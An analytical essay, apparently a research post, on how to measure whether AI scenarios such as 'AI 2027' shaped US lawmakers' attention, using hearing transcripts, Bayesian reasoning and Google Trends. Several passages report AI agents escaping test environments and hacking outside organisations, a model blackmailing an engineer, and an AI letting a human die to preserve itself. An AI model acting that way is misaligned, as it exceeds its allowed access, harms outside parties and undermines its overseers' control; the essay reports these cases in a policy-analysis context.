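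Of these rival causes, METR's result is the hardest to separate from *AI 2027*. It came out two weeks before the scenario, addressed the same question and supplied part of the scenario's argument. Some people may have learned of the METR trend only through *AI 2027*, in which case publishing the scenario did affect them. Others may have read the scenario because METR's graph had already alarmed them. A survey would need to ask people which they saw first.

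### Summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its own models had left a test environment and hacked another organisation. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson asking for immediate public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They gave the incidents as their first reason, calling them a possible "canary in the coal mine", and complained that Anthropic had failed to notice its models' attacks for months. Their other reason was that AI threatened to displace millions of workers, and they did not mention any published AI scenario.

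Four weeks later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. He wrote that those developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, agreed and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Solender reported that by 11 September dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action.

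The proposals ranged from a special session to a mandatory "kill switch". Casar had asked for hearings in August. Now he and Senator Bernie Sanders were about to introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Either Coxon's post moved Casar to a stronger position, or he had been moving toward it since July and the post gave him a good moment to announce it.

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the resignation post with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind the same bill, which it said "a decade of hearings, forums, and vetoed bills" had failed to do. But one of the three, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, had said in late July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while", according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The post cannot have started work that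 was already under way, but it might have sped the bill up or brought in a co-sponsor, since Thune's remark doesn't show when the other two senators joined him.

Lawmakers and people close to them gave several different reasons for acting:

| Who, in 2026 | What they wanted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Casar and 18 other House Democrats, August | Hearings with AI company heads | The agents' hacks; job losses |
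| Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune, September | A bipartisan safety bill | Largely Coxon's resignation, according to unnamed sources |
| Senator Hawley, September | Answers from OpenAI to 16 questions | The Hugging Face attack |
| Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, September | A vote on their bill to evaluate AI systems | Hacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" |
| Representative Foster, September | A House select committee on AI | Voters keep raising the subject |

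Most of these examples come from LaCasse (2026), *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The joint letter from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes from Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill in September 2025, so the incidents can explain why they pressed for a vote but not why the bill existed. Solender wrote that the insiders' warnings had "breathed new life into existing bipartisan proposals", which suggests that at least some of the seemingly new agenda was older work that had begun to get more attention.

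Foster's reason points to another rival cause. Superville and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, that AI had become a major election-year issue partly because of data centers. People in both parties were complaining about lost farmland, water supplies and rising electricity bills. These complaints alone could lead a member of Congress to talk about AI far more often in 2026 than in 2024.

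None of the reasons in the table is a published scenario. This is only moderate evidence against a scenario having directly prompted the September reaction, because politicians choose their public reasons to persuade. A senator who wants votes for a bill will cite a real hack before a story about the future, even if the story is what first got him interested.

The resignation is also hard to separate from the incidents. Coxon told Axios that he left because models were improving fast and becoming harder to monitor while companies were under pressure to race, and he said the recent cyber incidents made the danger evident. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee who backed him, also pointed to models that had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments", as Fortune (2026) reported. The incidents therefore reached Congress both directly and through the insiders they had helped to alarm.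 By 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations had told Senate leaders in a letter that the incidents and the whistleblowers "taken together" demanded a strong response (ARI, 2026).

Reuters found that Coxon's post drew a broader reaction than earlier safety warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff. This is consistent with the warning and the incidents having more effect together than separately. Earlier insider warnings had not moved Congress much, and the incidents alone had produced a letter from 19 Democrats, but the combination brought statements from dozens of members in three days. These numbers are not very comparable, though, because signing a letter during the August recess takes more effort than posting on X. Coxon's post also spread unusually widely. On 9 September, the day after it appeared, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass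 safety legislation, according to a Punchbowl News report that LaCasse cites. Some of the statements that followed may have been a response to that email more than to Coxon's post.

Whatever its cause, the surge of attention did not quickly lead to a law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

### Did scenarios prepare people for the news?

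Supporters of scenarios can accept all of this and still claim an important role for them, because people can interpret the same incident differently. One person may see the Hugging Face attack as an early sign that humans are losing control of AI, while another may see a company that ran a test carelessly. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reported that cybersecurity experts rejected "doomer" accounts of such threats and thought established security controls could manage them. Someone who had read *AI 2027* a year earlier might be more inclined to see a loss of control. The scenario would then have contributed to the reaction in 2026 even though the news triggered it. Rival causes don't rule this out, because the claim that scenarios prepare people to interpret news already assumes that news plays a part.

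A reader of the news in July 2026 could have drawn the darkest conclusion without any influence from the AI Futures Project. Stories about runaway machines were familiar from science fiction long before 2025, and the extinction statement had put the idea on front pages in 2023. Repeated warnings can also make people less receptive. One senior House Democrat told Solender that people who make extreme predictions like Coxon's usually undermine their own credibility. Having read a dramatic scenario might weaken the effect of the next warning on such a lawmaker.

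The conclusions lawmakers drew from the incidents are a partial test of whether scenarios influenced them. Kokotajlo, testifying to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September, used the attack to argue about what would happen once AI automates AI research. Casar and colleagues had earlier cited the same attack when raising concerns about the safety of hospitals and banks. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, wrote that the incident "loomed large" at the hearing, where Hawley argued for legal liability: "if you break it, you pay for it". Concerns about infrastructure and liability can arise without a scenario. If offices had started asking about automated research soon after the hack, before Kokotajlo or anyone like him had briefed them, that would be better evidence that the ideas were already in place.

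A stronger test would compare how much the same news moved people who had and hadn't encountered a scenario. In an invented example, researchers survey congressional staff in June 2026 and again in August. The share very worried about losing control of AI rises from 50% to 70% among those who had read *AI 2027*, and from 30% to 40% among the others. The rise is 10 points larger among readers, as the preparation account predicts. If scenarios made no difference to how people took the news, the two groups should have moved by about the same amount.

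This result could still mislead, because staff who chose to read *AI 2027* may follow AI more closely in general and have heard more about the incidents. The gap between readers and non-readers also nearly disappears when measured in relative rather than absolute terms, since worry grew by a factor of 1.4 among readers and 1.33 among non-readers. Researchers could address the first problem by randomly assigning half the staff to read a scenario and the other half to read an equally long text on something else, then waiting for news that nobody involved could have planned.

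The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises might allow something similar without a new experiment. If more congressional staffers wanted to play than the group had room for, and it chose among them more or less by chance, a researcher could compare the offices of those who got in with the offices of those who did not. If the preparation account is right, the first group of offices would have called for action sooner after the July incident and been more likely to treat the attack as a sign of what more capable systems might do. Staffers in both groups would have seen the same hacks, read the same posts and heard from the same voters.

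## Mentions in legislative records and officials' own accounts

The lawmakers who called for action on AI in September 2026 cited hacks, a resignation and worried voters, but a few letters and news reports are a small sample of what politicians say. Official records cover far more and are dated, so a researcher can compare what the same person said before and after a scenario came out.

### How to make a count

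Researchers first have to choose which records to search. In the United States, the Congressional Record prints what members say on the House and Senate floors, and committees publish transcripts of their hearings. Witnesses also submit written testimony, which often differs from what they say aloud. Hansard is the UK Parliament's equivalent of the Congressional Record. Government reports can also help, because their reference lists show some of what officials read.

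Searching only hearing transcripts, and not written statements, can change the result. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, testified to a House committee on 25 June 2025. His written statement contained the word "existential" three times, but he did not say it at the hearing. Someone who searched only the transcript would find the word in a member's question to him and might conclude that she had introduced it.

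The search term "2027" is too broad. In the official transcript of that hearing, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the number appears four times, each time spoken by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about either when powerful AI might arrive or how much electricity the industry would need. The exact title is too narrow, since a member might say "that forecast by the former OpenAI researcher" instead. A sensible list would add "Kokotajlo", "AI Futures Project" and "OpenBrain", the scenario's fictional company. Broader terms such as "superintelligence" and "loss of control" would also find speakers who had absorbed the scenario without naming it, but they would include everyone who got the same ideas elsewhere.

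Counts of mentions should separate witnesses from legislators. A witness who cites a scenario shows only that it reached the witness, and advocates and companies have their own reasons for raising a subject. Counts should also record what each speaker says about the scenario. In December 2023, the Senate held a forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". ITIF's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), from a technology think tank, recalled the groundless fear that a particle collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, though it added that policymakers should not ignore potential risks. A search for "doomsday" would count this statement despite its skepticism.

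Finally, the count should be compared with the total number of speeches that mention AI. Suppose members mention losing control of AI in 10 speeches one year and 30 the next, while speeches that mention AI at all go from 200 to 600. The count triples, but the share stays at 5%. Using the share adjusts for the general growth in talk about AI. It can also remove part of the scenario's effect, if the scenario led members to talk more about AI in general, so it is best to report both figures.

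Counts of mentions will be too low for recent months, because records appear late. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026) is the printed record of a hearing held on 10 September 2025, but the file dates from February 2026, so a count of printed hearings made that January would have missed it.

### What turns up for *AI 2027*

A web search for "AI 2027" in hearing transcripts finds no member of Congress who names the scenario. This is only weak evidence that none has, because search engines index transcripts poorly. Floor speeches and Hansard need separate searches.

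The June 2025 transcript is firmer evidence because it is complete. None of the fourteen members who spoke mentioned *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo or the AI Futures Project, and neither did the three witnesses.

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Dave Min's office, 2026) describes a House roundtable held in April 2026. It also mentions no published AI scenario, but it is a news story and would not include everything people said. According to the account, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Many of those present worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company had limited it to select customers.

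Members of Congress named many sources at the June hearing, including a film, a Politico analysis, an economist at MIT and several pieces of research by Anthropic. The absence of *AI 2027* is therefore a little more informative, at least for that morning, than it would be if they had rarely named their sources.

### From "cited" to "influenced"

Suppose a better search did find a senator who said she had read *AI 2027* and wanted a hearing about it. To conclude that the scenario shifted her attention, one has to accept four claims:

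- She, or someone who advises her, took in what the scenario says. (A speechwriter may only have wanted a vivid example.)
- She gave AI more time afterwards than before.
- The increase began after she came across the scenario.
- She would not have made the same change by the same date without it.

An official's remark about a published AI scenario is evidence that she took it in, but of little else. Her earlier speeches and diary can show whether and when her attention or timeline beliefs changed. It is harder to tell whether they would have changed without the scenario.

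Process tracing can test such a story within a single case. The researcher asks what traces each explanation should have left, then looks for them. An explanation that fails a hoop test is ruled out, but passing proves little. For example, the scenario can't explain the senator's interest unless she had some contact with it, direct or indirect, before that interest grew. Passing a smoking-gun test nearly confirms an explanation, while failing weakens it only slightly. The scenario explanation would pass if an aide had emailed the senator the scenario and she had replied "let's hold a hearing on this", but most real influence leaves no such email.

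If a researcher starts out 30% confident that the scenario influenced the senator, the odds are 3 to 7. Suppose officials influenced by the scenario are twice as likely to cite it as those who were not. By Bayes' rule, finding a citation then doubles the odds to 6 to 7, or about 46%. Even after a public citation, it is slightly more likely than not that the scenario had no influence. An email twenty times as likely from an influenced official would instead raise the original odds to 60 to 7, or about 90%.

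Finding no citation is stronger evidence against influence when officials often cite what they read. If 40% of influenced officials would cite the scenario and 20% of the others would, finding no citation lowers the probability of influence from 30% to 24%. If the figures are 2% and 1%, the ratio is still two to one, but the probability falls only to 29.8%. The null result for *AI 2027* would therefore count heavily against influence only if officials usually name the texts that change their minds, which seems unlikely.

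These inputs are judgments, and someone who starts at 60% will reach a different result. Writing them down at least shows where two people disagree and discourages counting the same evidence twice. If two members cite a scenario because they heard the same podcast, doubling the odds for each would overstate the evidence.

### Brad Sherman

Sherman, a California Democrat, held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing a few months after it came out. He recommended it and complained that AI companies were not really focused on the issue it raised. One admirer considered this a clear success for the book.

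But in a 2007 speech on the subject, Sherman had called "engineered intelligence" a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. He described a feedback loop in which intelligent computers help build more intelligent ones. He also reported that experts testifying to the House Science Committee expected a computer to exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years, or by about 2032. That is a year later than Lifland's median for AGI when *AI 2027* came out.

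The book can't have given Sherman a worry he had voiced 18 years earlier, and a politician with his record might well have recommended it whether or not it influenced him. If the chance that he would recommend it was 50% with influence and 45% without it, his recommendation raises a 30% prior probability of influence only to about 32%. The book may still have affected when he spoke and what he said. Its memorable title and bright cover may also have caught the attention of colleagues who had never thought about the issue, but to find out, a researcher would have to look at those colleagues' later statements rather than Sherman's.

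Several people who follow AI risk closely were astonished to learn of his 2007 speech, and one wondered how they had missed him for so long. Groups concerned about extinction had also been in touch with his office in recent years. Observers who credit a text with winning over a politician may not know the politician's history.

### JD Vance

Vance read *AI 2027*, but it is harder to say how it affected him. In February 2025, two months before it was published, he represented the United States at an AI summit in Paris and told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He was therefore already paying attention to AI, so any effect on his attention would be an increase from a high starting point. He doesn't seem to have said publicly before April 2025 when he expected AGI, and without such a statement, nobody can tell whether the scenario changed his timeline.

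Vance's later remarks are also hard to use as evidence. Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, published a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, on 15 May 2025. Six days later he published one with the vice president, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, which covered immigration, trade and the effects of AI on society. Douthat was likely to ask about AI after talking to Kokotajlo, so Vance's comments on it that week may reflect the scenario's influence on Douthat's questions more than on Vance's priorities.

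Speeches in which Vance chose the topic himself would be better evidence. If he had shifted after April 2025 from talking about opportunity to raising loss of control of AI unprompted, the scenario would be a serious candidate for the cause of the change, alongside everything else he read and heard that spring.

### The House hearing of 25 June 2025

Twelve weeks after *AI 2027* came out, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Observers were struck by how much members talked about AI escaping human control. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, judged that such awareness "would have been unthinkable just months ago". *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes Peter Wildeford calling the hearing the most "AGI-serious" discussion in the history of Congress.

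It is tempting to give the scenario some credit for this. The transcript allows a closer look, because several members said where their concerns came from:

| Member | What the member raised | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (D) | A rogue AI army; an AI that lets a man die to save itself | *The Matrix*; an Anthropic experiment |
| Dunn (R) | A model that blackmails an engineer | Clark's newsletter |
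| Tokuda (D) | A country losing control of its AI | Beall's testimony |
| Torres (D) | A race to superintelligence | None; he compared it to the Manhattan Project |
| Moran (R) | AI that does its own research and escapes control | None |

The members' remarks come close to smoking-gun evidence that they drew on Anthropic's research. Raja Krishnamoorthi described an AI called Alex and a human called Kyle, names from an experiment that the company had published the week before. He could hardly have got them from anywhere else. Neal Dunn's example came from tests of a model released in May. Nothing in the members' remarks points to *AI 2027* in the same way.

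Jill Tokuda's question also has a traceable source. She told Beall that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest "existential threats". He had used the word only in writing, so she or her staff had probably read his statement beforehand. If a scenario influenced her, it may have done so by shaping what Beall wrote or by making the committee more willing to invite him.

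Nathaniel Moran's remarks came closest to the plot of *AI 2027*. He said he understood that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, and asked how the United States could harness this while keeping China from doing the same. But automated research is also central to Aschenbrenner's essays and AI companies' stated plans, so the resemblance is weak evidence that he was drawing on the scenario.

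Some of the concern was older. Seth Moulton reminded the committee that he had written in the *Boston Globe* two years earlier about the danger of losing an AI arms race. Transformer also acknowledged that Washington had experienced something similar in spring 2023, but said that this time it felt "more grounded, more action-oriented, and more durable". Measuring a shift would require finding what each of the 14 members had said about AI before April 2025 and comparing it with comparable statements they made later.

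Drawing conclusions from a single hearing is risky. Altman testified to a Senate committee in May 2025, five weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. He said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", although at a hearing two years earlier he had proposed licensing powerful AI systems. The discussion this time was about building AI rather than restricting it. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was adapting to a changed mood. Someone who looked only at the 2025 hearing would conclude that Congress had become less worried since the scenario came out. But the two hearings had different members and witnesses, and either could be the unusual one.

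### Scoring every member of Congress

In January 2026, a blogger tried to avoid this problem by covering all of Congress. The blogger used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, with web search to look up each member's public statements on AI. The blogger then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views. The China scale ran from 0, for members who did not bring China into the subject, to 100, for members whose only motive was competition with China. The blogger plotted the scores against a measure of each member's ideology.

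Roughly 20 members of Congress, or about 4%, appeared to take AGI seriously. They came from both parties, although the members most worried about a risk to humanity were mostly Democrats. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of the total.

The scores are noisy, as the blogger admitted. A model's rating of a politician depends on the wording of the instructions, and the search step can miss statements or get them slightly wrong. The blogger checked many of the quotations and found at least one small error. Some placements also rest on very little evidence. Tokuda made the list largely because of her question at the June 2025 hearing, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, because he had interviewed Yudkowsky on a podcast in 2023.

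Crenshaw's case shows why the exercise can't reveal a scenario's effect: the exercise combines statements from different years into one score and has no measurement from before *AI 2027*. Twenty members might be a big increase on 2024 or none at all. In the quotations listed, none of those members mentions a published AI scenario. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is studying machine learning, mentioned Hinton. Bill Foster, who applied neural networks to physics in the 1990s, said he had become much more worried over five years and gave an analogy with deception in nature as his reason.

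A researcher could rerun the study, scoring what each member had said by 2 April 2025 and then what they said over the following year. The model doing the scoring should not see the dates. It should also score equal amounts of text from each period, because members have talked about AI more each year, and a member who says more has more chances to mention AGI. Unlike the January scores, this would measure change, but it would not show whether a scenario, a new model or a lobbyist had caused it.

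### Kokotajlo's testimony

Kokotajlo's appearance before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 is weaker evidence of the scenario's influence than it first seems. Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, never named it in his five-minute spoken statement. He introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who had resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly.

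Kokotajlo's evidence came almost entirely from later events. He cited the Hugging Face attack to argue that AIs would knowingly go beyond their assigned tasks, and pointed out that the AIs involved had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests. He twice quoted OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who had written that he barely looked at raw code any more. He complained that METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents, and for only six days. His proposals were also about the present. He wanted far more transparency, and he wanted companies to cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from about half to roughly 10%.

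The reasoning, though, follows the plot of *AI 2027*, from automated research to AIs with hidden goals. Kokotajlo and colleagues had published concrete predictions partly so that people could judge years later who was right. He once claimed such credit, remarking that the period in which people could read AIs' reasoning was ending "as I predicted it would".

It isn't clear that the scenario led to the hearing, either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 10 September that Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, was already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. In his letter to Altman, Hawley cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The scenario probably had more influence on the choice of witness. *AI 2027* made Kokotajlo well known, and without it the subcommittee might have invited someone who talked about something other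 than automated research. A researcher could test this by asking the subcommittee's staff who else they considered and why they chose Kokotajlo.

### Ceremonial citation and uncited influence

Officials sometimes praise texts they have not finished reading. When Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI in May 2026, Vice President Vance told NBC News that what he had read of it "sounds very profound", but admitted that he had not read all of it, according to OSV News (2026). As a Catholic, Vance has good reasons to be polite about an encyclical whatever he thinks of its argument. In a count of citations, his remark would look the same as one from someone who had changed his mind. A citation is better evidence of influence if the official gets a specific detail right or takes some political risk by making it.

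Researchers can also make the opposite error and miss influence because nobody cites the source. An advocacy group may read a scenario, brief an aide and supply a hearing question that doesn't name the scenario. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* called *AI 2027* "a timeline we need to take seriously". Such a group could pass the scenario's ideas to many offices without any transcript mentioning it.

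A British government report is a good test of how much a researcher can infer from an uncited resemblance. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures for policymakers to test their plans against. One of them, "Take-Off", has a lot in common with *AI 2027*. In both, AI research becomes automated, the United States and China race, the leading system hides goals it picked up in training, and a memo is leaked. Yet the report's long reference list does not include *AI 2027*. It does include a blog post by Altman and posts on social media, so informality can't explain the omission.

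The office developed its first set of scenarios in 2023 but published them in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. "Take-Off" grew out of two of them, "AI on a Knife Edge" and "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which both already dealt with AI systems whose goals go astray. That theme fails the hoop test for influence by *AI 2027*, because officials had written about it more than a year before *AI 2027* was published.

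*AI 2027* could have contributed to the 2026 revisions. The office rewrote all the narratives after the scenario was published, and it lowered this future's score for global cooperation so that the AI race became a key theme. Two years of news could also have contributed, including news about chips, tariffs and DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model the report describes as part of a new geopolitical landscape. Drafts and notes from the office's workshops with experts would help to separate these explanations. If the leaked memo first appeared in a draft soon after a participant had circulated *AI 2027*, that would be strong evidence of borrowing. If the memo was already in the 2023 text, the resemblance would be a coincidence.

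## Search interest, web traffic and views

Web traffic, video views and search data cover millions of people, whereas legislative records cover a few hundred politicians and the witnesses they invite. But these broader measures mostly capture exposure, and each counts something different.

### Visitors, views and minutes

Within weeks of publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people had visited its website and that 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. On its fundraising page, it put the first figure at about a million unique visitors. Web analytics usually count browsers rather than people, so someone who opens the site on a phone and a laptop counts twice. Video views count plays, so one person can add several.

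Neither figure shows who these people were. A million visitors could include hundreds of congressional aides or none, and many may have been AI enthusiasts who already expected AGI within a few years. The figures also don't show what visitors thought afterwards, since someone who left convinced that AGI would arrive in 2027 is counted the same as someone who thought it was science fiction.

Similarweb (2025), a company that estimates traffic to other organisations' websites, put the average visit to the scenario's site in October 2025 at 2 minutes 45 seconds. At 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 660 words of a 71-page document. The average would be about the same if 5% of visitors stayed for 45 minutes and everyone else left after half a minute, in which case a million visitors would include 50,000 who stayed long enough to read much of it. Similarweb also estimated that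 49% of visits ended after a single page. Those visits may include some long ones, because most of the story is on one page, and someone who read for half an hour and closed the tab before choosing an ending would be counted among them.

What visitors did next is more informative. The group's blog had about 5,000 subscribers soon after publication, or one for every 200 visitors. Counting posts about the scenario is less useful, because people can write about a text without opening it. Several Chinese posts gave its length as 76 pages, which suggests that their writers copied from one another.

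The largest audience figure is for a video retelling of *AI 2027*, released in July 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems. By December, the video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time (80,000 Hours, 2025), an average of about nine and a half minutes per view, or 29% of its length. The scenario therefore probably reached more people through YouTube than through its own website, though many viewers did not reach the ending.

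The organisation's next video was about Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which had called itself "MechaHitler". It cost slightly more to make, and viewers watched a larger share of it, but it got only 2.7 million views. This suggests that the scenario itself attracted viewers, though the first video had been out for three months longer and benefited from the novelty of a new channel. 80,000 Hours said that "we don't have good data on who's watching or whether it changes behavior". It guessed that an hour of watching was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. By that estimate, the 1.4 million hours of watching were worth between 4,700 and 467,000 hours of reading.

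### How Google Trends works

Google Trends is a free tool that charts how often people search for a term. It does not report the number of searches. For each day or week, Google takes a sample of searches and works out what share of them contain the term. It then sets the highest share in the chosen period to 100 and expresses every other point as a percentage of that peak. If k of the n sampled searches in a given week contain the term, then

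index = 100 × (k/n) ÷ (the highest k/n in the period),

rounded to a whole number. An invented example shows what this can do to a rarely used search term. A scenario comes out in week 3, and searches for "AI takeover" rise from 4 to 20 per 100 million.

| Week | Searches per 100 million | Index, term charted alone | Index, after a later peak of 200 | Index, charted with "pizza" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
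| 1 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 30 | 3 | 0 |

A rise of only 16 searches per 100 million can take a term from 20 to 100 when it is charted alone, making the scenario seem to have caused a sensation. If a hack a year later pushes the term to a new peak of 200 per 100 million, the original week's value drops from 100 to 10. On a chart that includes "pizza", at 40,000 per 100 million, the rise is too small to see. All three charts are correct. A screenshot of the first, without a comparison term, is evidence that something changed but not that many people cared.

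Google advises users to compare a term with common ones, such as foods or celebrities, to see its scale. Rounding makes this hard for rare terms, as the last column shows. *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series* (2020) addresses this with a bank of "anchor" queries that puts separate downloads on a common scale. Google has since begun testing a data service whose results, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Trends API Alpha*, stay comparable from one request to the next, unlike those on the website.

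Small spikes may also be sampling noise. Google draws a new sample every 24 hours, so the same request gives different numbers on different days (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025, *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*). *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) reports that two samples for a fairly popular economics topic can have a correlation as low as 0.496. If each sample is the true series plus independent noise of equal size, about half the variation in such a sample is noise. Averaging downloads from ten different days would cut the noise share to about 9%. Google also adds random fluctuations to protect privacy and shows very low volumes as zero.

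Changes in Google's methods can look like changes in public interest. Djorno and colleagues note that a new sampling strategy in January 2022 raised reported search volumes, which makes later figures hard to compare with earlier ones. In their flu data, the number of zeros rose by 40% at the start of 2024. A growing number of people also ask chatbots their questions, and a conversation with ChatGPT about *AI 2027* does not appear in Google Trends. People curious about AI are presumably more likely than most to use chatbots this way, so search data may increasingly undercount interest in AI.

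### Title searches and issue searches

Searches for a scenario's title are easy to attribute to its publication. Hardly anyone outside the project had a reason to search for *AI 2027* before its publication on 3 April 2025, and searches would have stayed near zero without it. Publication therefore caused nearly all of these searches, but they show only that people had heard of the scenario and wanted to find it.

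Even title searches can include unrelated interest, because Google Trends counts searches that contain the chosen words in any order, along with any others. Results for "AI 2027" therefore include searches for AI conferences or job forecasts for that year. Pilots and soldiers used the phrase "situational awareness" long before Aschenbrenner made it a title. "Kokotajlo" is less ambiguous, though some of those searches reflect interest in his departure from OpenAI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the easiest title to track, since few unrelated searches would probably contain all of its words.

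Searches for the wider issue, such as "AI risk", "superintelligence" or "when will AGI arrive", are closer to what people mean when they say a scenario shifted attention. But they are much harder to attribute to the scenario, because people made them before it existed and had many other reasons to make them afterwards. They give even less information about timeline beliefs, because someone who looks up when AGI will arrive may end up with an earlier date, a later one or no opinion.

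*Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a forum post, noted that searches for both terms jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high through 1 August and returned to their earlier trend the next day. One suggested cause was a European Commission consultation on AI rules that opened on 6 June, but its timetable did not fit the August drop. Public concern seldom starts and stops on particular days, so automated searches or a change in Google's processing would fit the pattern better, though nobody seems to have confirmed either.

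Anyone comparing spring with summer could easily have credited this rise to *AI 2027* or to the 80,000 Hours video, which came out in the middle of it. That July, one observer credited about 70% of a record peak in searches for AI risk to the Grok incident. The incident may well have caused a spike, but searches had already held at a higher level for a month, so the record height was partly due to whatever had happened on 5 June.

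### A causal model from 2023

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher used search data to test a related causal claim. Critics had complained that talk of human extinction, which surged that spring, was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and lost work. The researcher reasoned that if the critics were right, more searches about extinction risk should lead to fewer about those harms and the people who campaign against them.

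The obvious problem is that interest in AI as a whole was growing, which would raise both kinds of search. The researcher's model therefore treats general interest in AI as a common cause. In linear form, with each quantity in standard deviations, it is

X = aG + v

Y = bX + cG + u

where G is interest in AI generally, X is interest in extinction risk, and Y is interest in one present harm, critic or organisation. The terms u and v stand for everything else that affects Y and X. The effect of interest is b. The model estimates it, in essence, by comparing times when general interest in AI was similar but interest in extinction risk differed.

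The data ran from January 2022 and covered 14 outcomes, including these:

| Search topic | Estimated effect (b) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender, a linguist critical of AI hype | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 |
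| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

The interval includes zero for ten of the 14. The effects that stand out are modest. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations would take a topic from an average week to one busier than about 62% of weeks. Copyright is the main sign of distraction, but most searches for it have nothing to do with AI. Copyright searches also rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the spring of 2023. The negative estimate means only that they tended to be lower when extinction risk got more attention than general interest in AI would predict.

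The result depends on u and v being independent, meaning that nothing apart from general interest in AI affects both kinds of search. This assumption is unlikely to hold. For example, a news story about the extinction statement might quote the Algorithmic Justice League's founder in reply, leading readers to search for both. The estimated effect of interest in extinction risk would then include searches that the story caused. The researcher expected such confounders and called the result weak evidence, but still some evidence.

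As a check, the researcher ran the model on well-known figures in AI safety, for whom the effect ought to be positive. The estimate was 0.3 for the computer scientist Stuart Russell but only 0.1 for Yudkowsky, whose article in *Time* was part of that spring's surge. If the method yields such a small effect where a strong link is almost certain, near-zero results elsewhere don't rule out a real effect. In Yudkowsky's case, some of the influence also ran the other way, since his article led people to search for extinction risk, and the model doesn't include that effect. Later work, including *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), supports the researcher's conclusion on the original question.

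### Using the model on a scenario

To adapt the model to *AI 2027*, a researcher could let X be searches for the title and Y be searches for "AI takeover" or "superintelligence", with G still measuring general interest in AI. Then b would estimate how much interest in the scenario raises interest in the issue.

Adjusting for G is less risky here than adjusting for press coverage, because so many people already search for AI that one text could hardly change the total. G would still be partly a mediator if a scenario led some readers to search for AI in general.

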